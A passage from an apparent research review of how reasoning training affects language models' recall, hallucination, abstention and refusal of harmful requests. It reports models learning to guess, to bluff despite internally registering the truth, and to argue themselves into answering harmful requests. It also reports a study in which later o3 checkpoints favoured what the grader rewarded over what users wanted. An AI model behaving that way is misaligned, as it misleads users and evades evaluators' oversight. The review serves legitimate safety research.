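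R1 writes out its reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer, so the first column compares models that differ both in training and in whether they reason before answering. When both models work through guided steps, R1's lead on PopQA disappears and its lead on medical codes shrinks from 24 points to 7.5. V3 must therefore already have stored much of the information it failed to produce when asked for only the answer.

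DeepSeek released V3.1 as one model with a thinking setting, so the two versions in the table presumably share their weights. Their scores differ by 27 points with the answer-only prompt, a larger gap than the one between V3 and R1. Thinking alone can evidently produce a gap that looks like an effect of reasoning training.

R1's remaining lead on medical codes may come from its training, but that training also included factual questions and multiple-choice science, not just mathematics. Zhang and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. R1's advantage also depended on the task. On questions about the nearest shared category of two patent codes, V3 recalled the path better when the codes were close together in the classification, and R1 did better when they were further apart. There were only 20 questions at each distance.

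Training a model to imitate another's solutions seems to help less. On medical codes, with the answer-only prompt, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's solutions scored 37.5%, about the same as the instruction-tuned version (37.9%) and well below Alibaba's reasoning version (48.2%). Among 40 wrong answers from the R1-trained version, the most common failure was writing words such as "wait" but keeping the first guess.

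Developers sometimes publish scores for each stage of training, which allows a more closely matched comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports PopQA and mathematics scores for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its PopQA score was 20.8% after SFT and 24.7% after training on pairs of better and worse responses. During the final stage, RL, the PopQA score fell to 23.7% while the MATH score rose from 92.4% to 95.1%. This suggests that RL had little effect on recall, even as mathematics improved. But the RL data was not limited to mathematics, and this is a single model.

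Harmon and colleagues found forgetting in every category for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model whose training ended with RL. The other released reasoning models they compared with base models forgot much less. Alibaba trained this model with other methods as well as RL, so the result doesn't show which stage caused the forgetting. The model may still store some of the facts it seems to have forgotten.

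Comparing a trained model's scores with thinking on and off does not show how training changed its recall. Suppose a model recalls 60% of a set of facts before mathematics training. Afterward, it recalls 50% with thinking off and 60% with thinking on. A study of the trained model would report that thinking adds 10 points, although training made direct recall worse and thinking only brings it back to the original 60%. The study would report the same 10 points if training had left direct recall at 60% and thinking raised it to 70%. Telling these cases apart requires scores from before the training.

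Running WikiProfile on a model before and after RL on mathematics alone, with thinking both on and off, would answer most of the remaining questions. If training erases facts, the model should complete fewer passages. If training only makes facts harder to recall, the model should complete as many passages as before but answer fewer questions. If training teaches the model to search its memory better, scores should rise with thinking on and stay about the same with thinking off.

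## Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A model that can't recall a fact can admit it or make up an answer. An accuracy score gives zero for both, so reasoning training can raise accuracy while making a model less trustworthy. Researchers call a plausible falsehood a hallucination, but they count hallucinations in different ways.

### Three rates from one set of answers

Suppose a model answers C questions correctly, answers W wrongly and abstains on A. Then:

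accuracy = C / (C + W + A)

wrong answers among all questions = W / (C + W + A)

wrong answers among questions not answered correctly = W / (W + A)

The third rate measures how often the model guesses instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer. It is 100% for a model that always guesses and 0% for one that always abstains. "Hallucination rate" can mean either the second or the third rate, and for long responses it usually means the share of claims that are false.

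Here is an invented model, tested on 100 questions before and after reasoning training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Abstained | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Wrong among all questions | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong among questions not answered correctly | 33% | 90% |
| Correct among attempted questions | 67% | 53% |

In the simplest case, the model now guesses on 35 questions where it used to abstain, and gets 10 of them right. If each wrong answer deducts λ points, the score goes from 40 − 20λ to 50 − 45λ, so the old model scores higher whenever the penalty is more than 0.4 of a point.

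### Why guessing pays

Let p be the chance that a guess is right. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess has an expected reward of p and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing wins however small p is. If a wrong answer costs λ, the expected reward of a guess is

p − λ(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

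The advantage formula used in RL turns this incentive into a change in the model. Suppose that 8 of 16 sampled responses abstain and 8 guess, and 2 of the guesses are right. With no penalty for wrong answers, each right guess has an advantage of about +2.6, while each wrong guess or abstention has an advantage of about −0.4, so the update discourages abstaining as much as guessing wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5 for guesses and 0 for abstentions, so the update favours abstaining.

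Benchmarks create the same incentive for developers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks the version of a model that scores best on such tests will tend to pick one that guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination starts before any reasoning training. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Later training can teach the model to abstain on those questions or to keep guessing.

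They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and that it would lose t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Researchers could also use this to test calibration without asking the model to state a percentage. They can ask the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and check that the model abstains more as the threshold rises and is right often enough when it does answer.

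A penalty that is too large for the model's ability causes the opposite failure. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, both runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to nearly every problem. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above break-even, the model kept answering in the single run. It probably did so because it got better at the problems during training, which raised the break-even penalty.

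### A different explanation from training dynamics

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give three other reasons why a reward of 1 or 0 might produce hallucinations.

The first is noise. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the training signal is zero most of the time and occasionally large. Its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), and its standard deviation relative to its mean is

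√((1 − p) / p)

At p = 1%, the noise is about ten times the signal. (The variance itself is small when p is small, although the paper describes it as extremely high. Only the relative noise grows.)

The second reason is that a model has to keep sampling varied responses to find rare correct answers, and Li and Ng argue that this exploration raises the risk of invented ones. The third is that a model can get stuck on one wrong answer, because it learns nothing from a question when every attempt scores zero.

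These three arguments better explain why errors might persist through training than why they would increase. The second also fits poorly with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that RL made a model use fewer strategies per question. The third applies equally to a model that always says "I don't know", since such a model also earns zero every time. None of the three includes abstention as an option, so they can't explain why a model that used to abstain would stop, whereas the guessing incentive does.

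### Abstention before and after training

The most direct test of the incentive is to train a model on mathematics problems that all have answers, then give it problems that don't. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used RL to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition problems. To make unanswerable problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini edit solvable ones, for instance by deleting a necessary number. They told the model in each prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

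Refusals of unanswerable problems fell in all four models. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before RL and 8% after. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Test | Ordinary RL | RL with 10% unanswerable problems |
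|---|---|---|
| UMWP, refused | 8% | 85% |
| The study's own unanswerable problems, refused | 2% | 90% |
| SelfAware (unanswerable factual questions), refused | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K, correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH500, correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems), correct | 57% | 50% |

The model still solved most of the answerable mathematics problems, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse all mathematics. The SelfAware result can't rule out blanket refusal on factual questions, because all 1,032 questions Shi and colleagues used are unanswerable, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. They take the result as evidence that the model learned the limits of its knowledge, but showing that would require testing it on answerable factual questions too.

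Some of the training data also rewarded the wrong behaviour. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits, they judged only 87% of them to be properly unanswerable. The remedy also works better for some models than others. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused only 4% of UMWP when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, and it didn't change much until that share reached 30%. With a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, down from 55% when it trained on no unanswerable problems.

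*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total, including some that have false premises, concern recent events or leave out essential information. One example is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, which omits the dog's weight. A response counts as abstention if it declines to give a definite answer, which includes asking for the missing information. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

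AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. The share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained fell by 24% on average. It also fell on unanswerable mathematics and science questions, even though the training was supposed to improve performance in those subjects. On some of these questions, s1.1 made up the missing number and solved the resulting problem.

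Both of those reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions and were not directly rewarded for right answers. To see the effect of RL, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models released with a copy from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during SFT and during training on pairs of better and worse responses, then declined during RL with verifiable rewards. For questions with missing context, though, the sharpest drop came during SFT, so training data can evidently teach a model to answer such questions anyway, even before RL begins.

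### Hallucination rates of released models

Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence, because the models differ in more than one training step. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked models for long factual responses on six benchmarks and checked each claim against web search results. On average, 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims were supported, compared with 44.7% of R1's. For Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the figures were 51.4% and 38.3%. QwQ's responses contained more supported claims than Qwen's (27.3 against 21.9), but also more unsupported ones. R1's responses contained fewer supported claims than V3's.

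Li and Ng also found R1 less truthful than V3 on three benchmarks, and the gaps were much larger for small distilled models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% on HaluEval, but this is so far below guessing that it probably reflects unreadable answers, as with other SFT models. In the same table, however, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

The best-known product comparison comes from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' safety tests. The comparison used PersonQA, a private set of questions about people. Willison (2025), a programmer who reproduced the card's table on a blog, could find no further details of the test and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines. One of those news stories, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), also gives hallucination rates for two non-reasoning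 models.

| Model | Thinks before answering | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | Yes | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | – | 19% |
| GPT-4o | No | – | 30% |

The two rates in each row don't add up to 100%, so they can't both be shares of attempted answers. If they are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. The change from o1 to o3 is then much like the invented example above, with accuracy up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. But both are reasoning models, so we can learn little about the effect of reasoning training from comparing them. Reasoning models also have both the lowest and the highest rates in the table.

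Later that year, OpenAI published a factuality chart for GPT-5, based on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. The thinking version made incorrect claims 4.5% of the time, against 9.6% for the version that answers quickly, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. It also made more correct claims per response than the quick version (7.2 against 5.9), so it didn't get the lower rate by saying less. These rates are not comparable with PersonQA because a model with browsing can look facts up.

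High accuracy and frequent guessing still occurred together in 2026. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate must be a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower hallucination rates, at 36% and 50%. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning training does not inevitably produce a high rate.

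### Rewards for abstaining

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to fix the incentive in models that had already learned to reason. Their reward has three parts:

- 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer
- between 0 and 1 point for the share of facts in the reasoning that an outside knowledge source supports
- 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one

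They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different combinations of these and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. The share of correct answers below is 100% minus the shares of wrong answers and refusals.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format only | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and supported facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
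| All three | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but −1 for a refusal | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

The full reward cut wrong answers by 20 points but did not increase correct answers, so all of the improvement came from refusals. Rewarding supported facts without rewarding refusals did not reduce errors.

The answer part of the reward predicts this pattern. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points on average, which beats the 1 point for refusing only if p is above two thirds. If a refusal scores −1 instead, guessing is better whenever p is above zero. The model was right in only about 2% of its attempts at these questions, so a model that maximized the full reward would have refused nearly all of them.

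The training did not clearly harm reasoning. The GPQA-Diamond score fell from 40.9% to 36.9% in the main test, but rose from 45.5% to 47.0% when the researchers averaged results over five responses to each question. The AIME 2025 score rose slightly under both methods.

Other experiments show how much accuracy a model loses by abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 40.2%, up from 22.3%. On GPQA it abstained on 27.5%, and accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so most of the questions it abstained on were ones it would have got wrong. Abstaining always earns a reward of 1, so a model could maximize its reward by abstaining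 on every question, though the trained model evidently had not learned to do this.

The trade-off can also get much worse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) used RL to train models that use a search engine, varying the share of unanswerable questions in the training data.

| Unanswerable training questions | Accuracy | Refused | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
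| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

Going from 20% to 30% lowered accuracy by 12 points and made the attempted answers only 1 point more accurate. By then the model was refusing questions that it could answer about as well as the ones it still attempted. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining worked best, cutting wrong answers on multiple-choice questions with little loss of correct ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for explaining what information is missing, which is more useful than a bare "I don't know".

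### Rewards for true statements

A model can't simply abstain when someone asks for a biography. It has to decide which details to include. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to think before writing such responses. With F supported claims out of T in total, the reward for a response in the right format was

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0)

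The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. They found out why the third matters when they left it out.

| Training | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per response | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| RL, accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
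| RL, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second RL model had the best factual scores and the least popular responses because it padded its responses with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's response to a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes contained a disclaimer that it had few details, followed by facts about immigration law.

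The version trained for accuracy and relevance gave more accurate and more detailed responses than the original model, and a GPT-4o judge slightly preferred them. Training and the final test used the same method of checking claims, though different models did the checking, and no people verified the results. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to that method.

Li and Ng instead rewarded individual steps. Their method checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages and discourages sentences that contradict them, even if the final answer is right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. The model's MATH500 score rose from 35.7% to 75.5%, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Ordinary RL on the same data did worse on both MATH500 and HaluEval.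 This fits the earlier finding that reasoning containing a false fact leads to a wrong answer more often.

### Whether reasoning or the reward does the harm

Two results suggest that the reward, more than reasoning itself, makes models unreliable. Shi and colleagues reversed the loss of abstention by changing a tenth of the problems and rewarding refusals on them. Chen and colleagues taught a model to think at length while making it more accurate.

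The reward can also cause bluffing in a model that writes no reasoning before its verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. When training rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof, the model correctly rejected at least 90% of the conclusions that didn't follow. When training rewarded an unproved "it follows" more than an attempt to prove that it doesn't, the model usually ended up answering "it follows" for nearly every conclusion.

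RL changed these models' answers without erasing the information needed to answer correctly. Before RL, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's hidden states. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked a puzzle whose conclusion follows above one whose conclusion doesn't in 92–99% of pairs. Studies of unanswerable questions provide similar evidence. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but still don't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in reasoning that ended in a definite answer, and a system prompt describing when to abstain made the models abstain more often.

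One result does suggest that longer thinking reduces abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 tokens to as much as 4,096, the model got more answerable questions right, but it abstained less on UMWP and no more often on unanswerable GSM8K problems. The weights were the same, so the extra thinking must have caused the change. But s1.1 was trained to think on worked solutions, and a model that has seen only problems with answers may use the extra tokens to produce an answer even when none exists. Repeating the test on a model trained with some unanswerable problems would show whether longer thinking still reduces abstention.

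The evidence suggests that changes in abstention depend mainly on what the training rewards or demonstrates. SFT on solutions that always reach an answer can harm abstention, just as a reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" can. The cause of the extra false claims in long responses is less certain, because nobody has yet measured long-form accuracy before and after RL on mathematics alone.

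## Refusals and other safety behaviour after reasoning training

A mathematics dataset contains no harmful requests or refusals, but every worked solution in it ends in an answer. If training on such data makes a model guess at questions it used to leave unanswered, it might also make the model comply with requests it used to refuse.

### The same mathematics with and without thinking

Ren and colleagues checked for this in their long SFT experiment by comparing Qwen3-14B-Base with the versions trained on the same solutions with and without the thinking part. They gave the models harmful requests from the HEx-PHI set, and GPT-4.1 rated how harmful each response was from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

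| Qwen3-14B-Base | Attack success rate | Responses with self-justifying phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Trained without thinking | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained with thinking | 53.7% | 67.3% |

These percentages fit a test of 300 requests, so the rise from 20.0% to 23.3% is about ten requests and could be chance, but the rise to 53.7% is too large for that. Attack success also rose much more with thinking than without it for Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base. Both versions were trained on the same mathematics, so the subject matter can't be what weakened the refusals.

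The last column of the table counts a pattern the researchers noticed in the responses. Before training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. After training with thinking, a typical response first notes that the request is dangerous or illegal. It then justifies answering, for instance on the grounds that the information is educational or useful for research, and gives the harmful details surrounded by warnings. The published examples range from weapons and money laundering to a reckless trading strategy, so "successful attacks" vary considerably in how harmful they are.

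Ren and colleagues suggest that models learn persistence from the thinking traces. A model that has learned to try another approach when it gets stuck on a problem may also work around its own tendency to refuse.

The phrase counts are weak support for this idea. Across the saved versions of the model trained with thinking, the share of self-justifying responses had a correlation of 0.98 with the attack success rate, but any two quantities that rise during one training run will correlate. Longer responses are also more likely to contain a phrase that the detector matches. Training without thinking made the phrases five times as common but barely changed the attack success rate, so a model can write them and still withhold the harmful details.

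The comparison of attack success rates is stronger evidence, but a model trained with thinking also thinks before it answers a harmful request, and the other version doesn't. The 30-point difference could therefore come from changes to the weights in training, the extra text at test time, or both.

### What a refusal means in a base model

Qwen3-14B-Base had no refusal training, yet it gave a fully harmful response to only a fifth of the requests. It probably learned some refusals from pretraining text, which now includes many chatbot conversations. It may also have failed to write responses good enough to score a 5. If so, any training that improved its responses would raise the attack success rate, and the rise would be weak evidence of a change in safety.

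Another test in the study counts against this second explanation. A separate model scored the quality of responses to ordinary requests. The average score rose from 0.53 before training to 1.42 after training with thinking and 2.11 after training without it. The version trained without thinking was the most helpful on these requests, yet it was hardly more harmful than the base model.

Cheng and colleagues included two refusal tests in their comparison of SFT and RL on mathematics. They gave the models prompts from WildGuardTest and from WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, and scored refusal accuracy with the WildGuard classifier.

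| Test | Model | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Qwen3-14B-Base | 74.0% | 24.5% | 66.3% |
| | Gemma-3-12B-IT | 77.1% | 48.9% | 75.9% |
| WildJailbreak | Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.4% | 3.9% | 21.0% |
| | Gemma-3-12B-IT | 27.3% | 6.2% | 25.6% |

Before training, the Qwen base model did almost as well as Gemma, which had already learned to follow instructions and refuse. A starting score of 74% therefore doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

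The SFT scores probably overstate the damage to safety. The SFT models ran with thinking on, under the same 4,096-token limit that probably explains their 0.0% on science questions. A response cut off mid-deliberation contains no refusal, so the classifier may count it as compliance even if it contains nothing harmful. Since the WildGuardTest scores did not fall to zero, many responses must have reached a refusal or stated one early.

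The RL scores are easier to trust, because the Qwen RL model improved on the science questions under that limit. Its refusal scores fell by about 8 points on both tests, and by about half as much when the training included code. Gemma's fell by less than 2 points. The smaller drop might mean that deliberately trained refusals withstand further training better than ones absorbed from text, but RL also barely changed Gemma's performance in mathematics, so there was little change of any kind that could have affected its refusals.

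### Models that had already learned to refuse

Lost refusals are easier to detect when the original model refuses reliably. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with s1.1-7B, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 reasoning traces. The share of safe responses fell from 97% to 28% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and from 94.6% to 38.0% on StrongREJECT, another such set. The drop on WildJailbreak was much smaller, from 56.8% to 48.8%, because disguised requests had often drawn unsafe responses from the original model too.

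OpenThinker-7B is another reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that it gave harmful responses to 43% of JailbreakBench prompts. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two different sets of reasoning traces therefore undid much of its safety training in both cases.

The weaker refusals may come from further training in general rather than from reasoning traces in particular. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals even when the user means no harm. Li and colleagues also tested a Llama model trained further on medicine and another trained further on finance, which gave harmful responses to 66% and 47% of JailbreakBench prompts, respectively. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a study needs a control model that has had the same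 amount of further training on ordinary answers. Ren and colleagues included such a control, trained without thinking, but they started from base models. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a model that had already learned to refuse.

### An audit of six kinds of behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of behaving safely. Kini and colleagues compared released reasoning models with instruction-tuned baselines on six dimensions:

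- **Safety:** refusing harmful requests.
- **Toxicity:** continuing an offensive text without adding more abuse.
- **Stereotyping:** disagreeing with prejudiced statements.
- **Machine ethics:** judging whether an everyday action is wrong.
- **Privacy:** withholding personal details that appear earlier in the prompt.
- **Robustness to unfamiliar questions:** answering questions about news from 2023, and declining to answer ones about late 2025, after the models' training data ends.

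The models had between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The three SFT models used in most of the tests belong to the s1.1 series. The distilled models are the ones DeepSeek made from R1, and the RL group includes DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model.

The paper's summary chart shows a decline on all six dimensions, but no single group of models declined on all of them. The safety result comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result from RL models, and the other four from SFT models. On privacy, the chart shows protection falling from 77.6% to 17.3% for the SFT models, which disclosed personal details in 82.7% of cases even after being shown three examples of refusing. The distilled models disclosed them in only 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the baselines.

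The most striking result was on short moral questions, where the SFT models had an accuracy of 25.7% and refused 82.7% of the questions, while the instruction-tuned models had an accuracy of 59.1% and refused 0.5%. Several details point to a problem with how the SFT models answered, rather than to a model that had become less ethical and far too cautious.

Accuracy here covers only the questions a model answered. The smallest SFT model answered none, so the 25.7% is an average over the other two. Each question has two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong", so guessing would score about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training, scored 26.4%. When the prompt included five example answers, the smallest SFT model went from refusing every question to refusing none, so its earlier refusals can hardly have been moral caution. But the two larger SFT models refused more often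 with the examples than without them.

The SFT models weren't cautious elsewhere either, since they wrote more toxic text and revealed more personal details. They declined 77% of the questions about late 2025, but also 74% of those about 2023, so their refusals didn't reflect the limits of their knowledge.

### Which baseline a safety comparison needs

For toxicity and ethics accuracy, Kini and colleagues compare each group of reasoning models with the average of all five instruction-tuned models, including those with no counterpart in the group. The table instead pairs each reasoning model with its own baseline, using their results for individual models. The first figure in each cell is the average for those baselines, and the second is the average for the reasoning models. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100.

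| Behaviour | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 24.0 → 41.9 | 9.7 → 31.4 | 20.0 → 20.3 |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 18.7 → 40.9 | 6.8 → 20.9 | 15.6 → 13.8 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.8% → 4.5% | 5.7% → 14.4% | 4.5% → 10.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% → 82.7% | 0.0% → 15.8% | 0.7% → 32.0% |
| Correct among moral questions answered | 59.6% → 25.7% | 77.5% → 53.3% | 53.4% → 52.5% |

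Comparing each model with its own baseline changes two of the paper's conclusions. Kini and colleagues find that RL kept ethics accuracy close to the baseline, but the RL models' own baselines were unusually good at this test, and the RL models score 24 points below them. They also find that SFT increased toxicity the most, but under neutral instructions the difference from the models' own baselines is slightly larger for RL (22 points) than for SFT (18 points).

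The averages also depend heavily on one small model, DeepScaleR, which gave stereotyped responses 43% of the time. The other two RL models in that test almost never did.

Even the paired figures don't isolate the effect of each kind of training, because many of the baselines are not the models from which training started. DeepScaleR's developers began their RL run from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is also in the audit. Measured against that starting point, RL changed rather little:

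| | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyped responses | 16% | 39% | 43% |
| Moral questions refused | 0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |

Most of the difference that the audit attributes to RL in this model was there before the RL began.

Li and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled series did not start from safety-trained models. If one of these models complies with more harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reason may be that it never learned to refuse them.

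Someone choosing between two released models should compare those two, even if they were trained differently, but measuring the effect of a training step requires a matched baseline. If that baseline is a base model, the study can show how reasoning training changed refusals learned from pretraining text, but not whether deliberate safety training would have withstood reasoning training.

### Drift from the original model

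Kini and colleagues propose that these changes all occur because reasoning training changes how the model responds overall, and nothing in the training protects its safe behaviour. They measured this change with KL divergence, sampling responses from the reasoning model and comparing their probability under that model and the instruction-tuned one.

| Prompts | Distillation | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
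| Recent news | 12 | 8 | 294 |
| Moral questions | 27 | 19 | 410 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 357 | 346 | 474 |

By comparison, ordinary instruction tuning moved the base model by 9 to 23 on the same prompts. The SFT model, s1.1-1.5B, moved the furthest on every set and had the worst results on moral questions and toxicity, which fits the explanation.

The measure adds up differences over every token, so a model that writes longer responses will appear to have drifted further even if its difference per token is the same. For example, a difference of 0.1 per token gives a divergence of 10 for a response of 100 tokens and 400 for one of 4,000.

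The amount of drift also doesn't show whether a model's behaviour got better or worse. The same SFT model gave stereotyped responses about as often as its baseline (15.6% against 16%), while DeepScaleR, which had drifted less on every set of prompts measured, gave them 43% of the time. The researchers measured drift only in models with 1.5 billion weights and describe the analysis as diagnostic. Measuring drift can't replace safety tests, though a large drift is a reason to run them.

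### Pleasing the grader

Refusal tests measure what a model does, but RL may also change its goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

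This experiment affects how far we can trust tests of compliance with harmful requests, although it didn't measure compliance itself. A model that adjusts its answers to suit whoever is scoring it might refuse harmful requests in a test it recognises and comply with them elsewhere.

### Restoring refusals and what it costs

Developers can train a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests again. Xie and colleagues did this to s1.1-7B with three existing datasets of safe responses. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a refusal. STAR-1 has longer reasoning based on written safety policies. R1-ACT has reasoning that covers what the user wants and whether it is harmful, followed by a decision on how to respond.

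All three restored refusals almost completely, but the model's scores on reasoning tests fell sharply, a loss researchers call the safety tax. In the table, "reasoning" is the average of GPQA-Diamond, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and "safe responses" is the average of JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. BeaverTails is a fourth set of prompts, graded by a different model.

| Safety training for s1.1-7B | Reasoning | Safe responses | Harmful responses on BeaverTails |
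|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 39.9% |

The researchers suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text it would not have written itself, since other models or people wrote the safe responses. To remedy this, they prompted s1.1-7B to rewrite each piece of reasoning and each answer in its own words, then trained it on the result. They used the original text if a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or turned into commentary on the task.

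This cut the loss in reasoning from 39 points to 9 for DirectRefusal, but recovered only 3 of the 17 points lost for STAR-1. The idea fits the earlier finding that SFT changes a model's wording much more than RL does, because RL trains the model on its own responses.

The size of the safety tax may depend partly on the tests, which limited responses to 5,000 tokens. Even before safety training, SFT on reasoning traces had raised the model's MATH500 score from 19.2% to 81.4% but halved its MMLU-Pro score, from 57.4% to 28.7%. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that answer format and length affect the scores.

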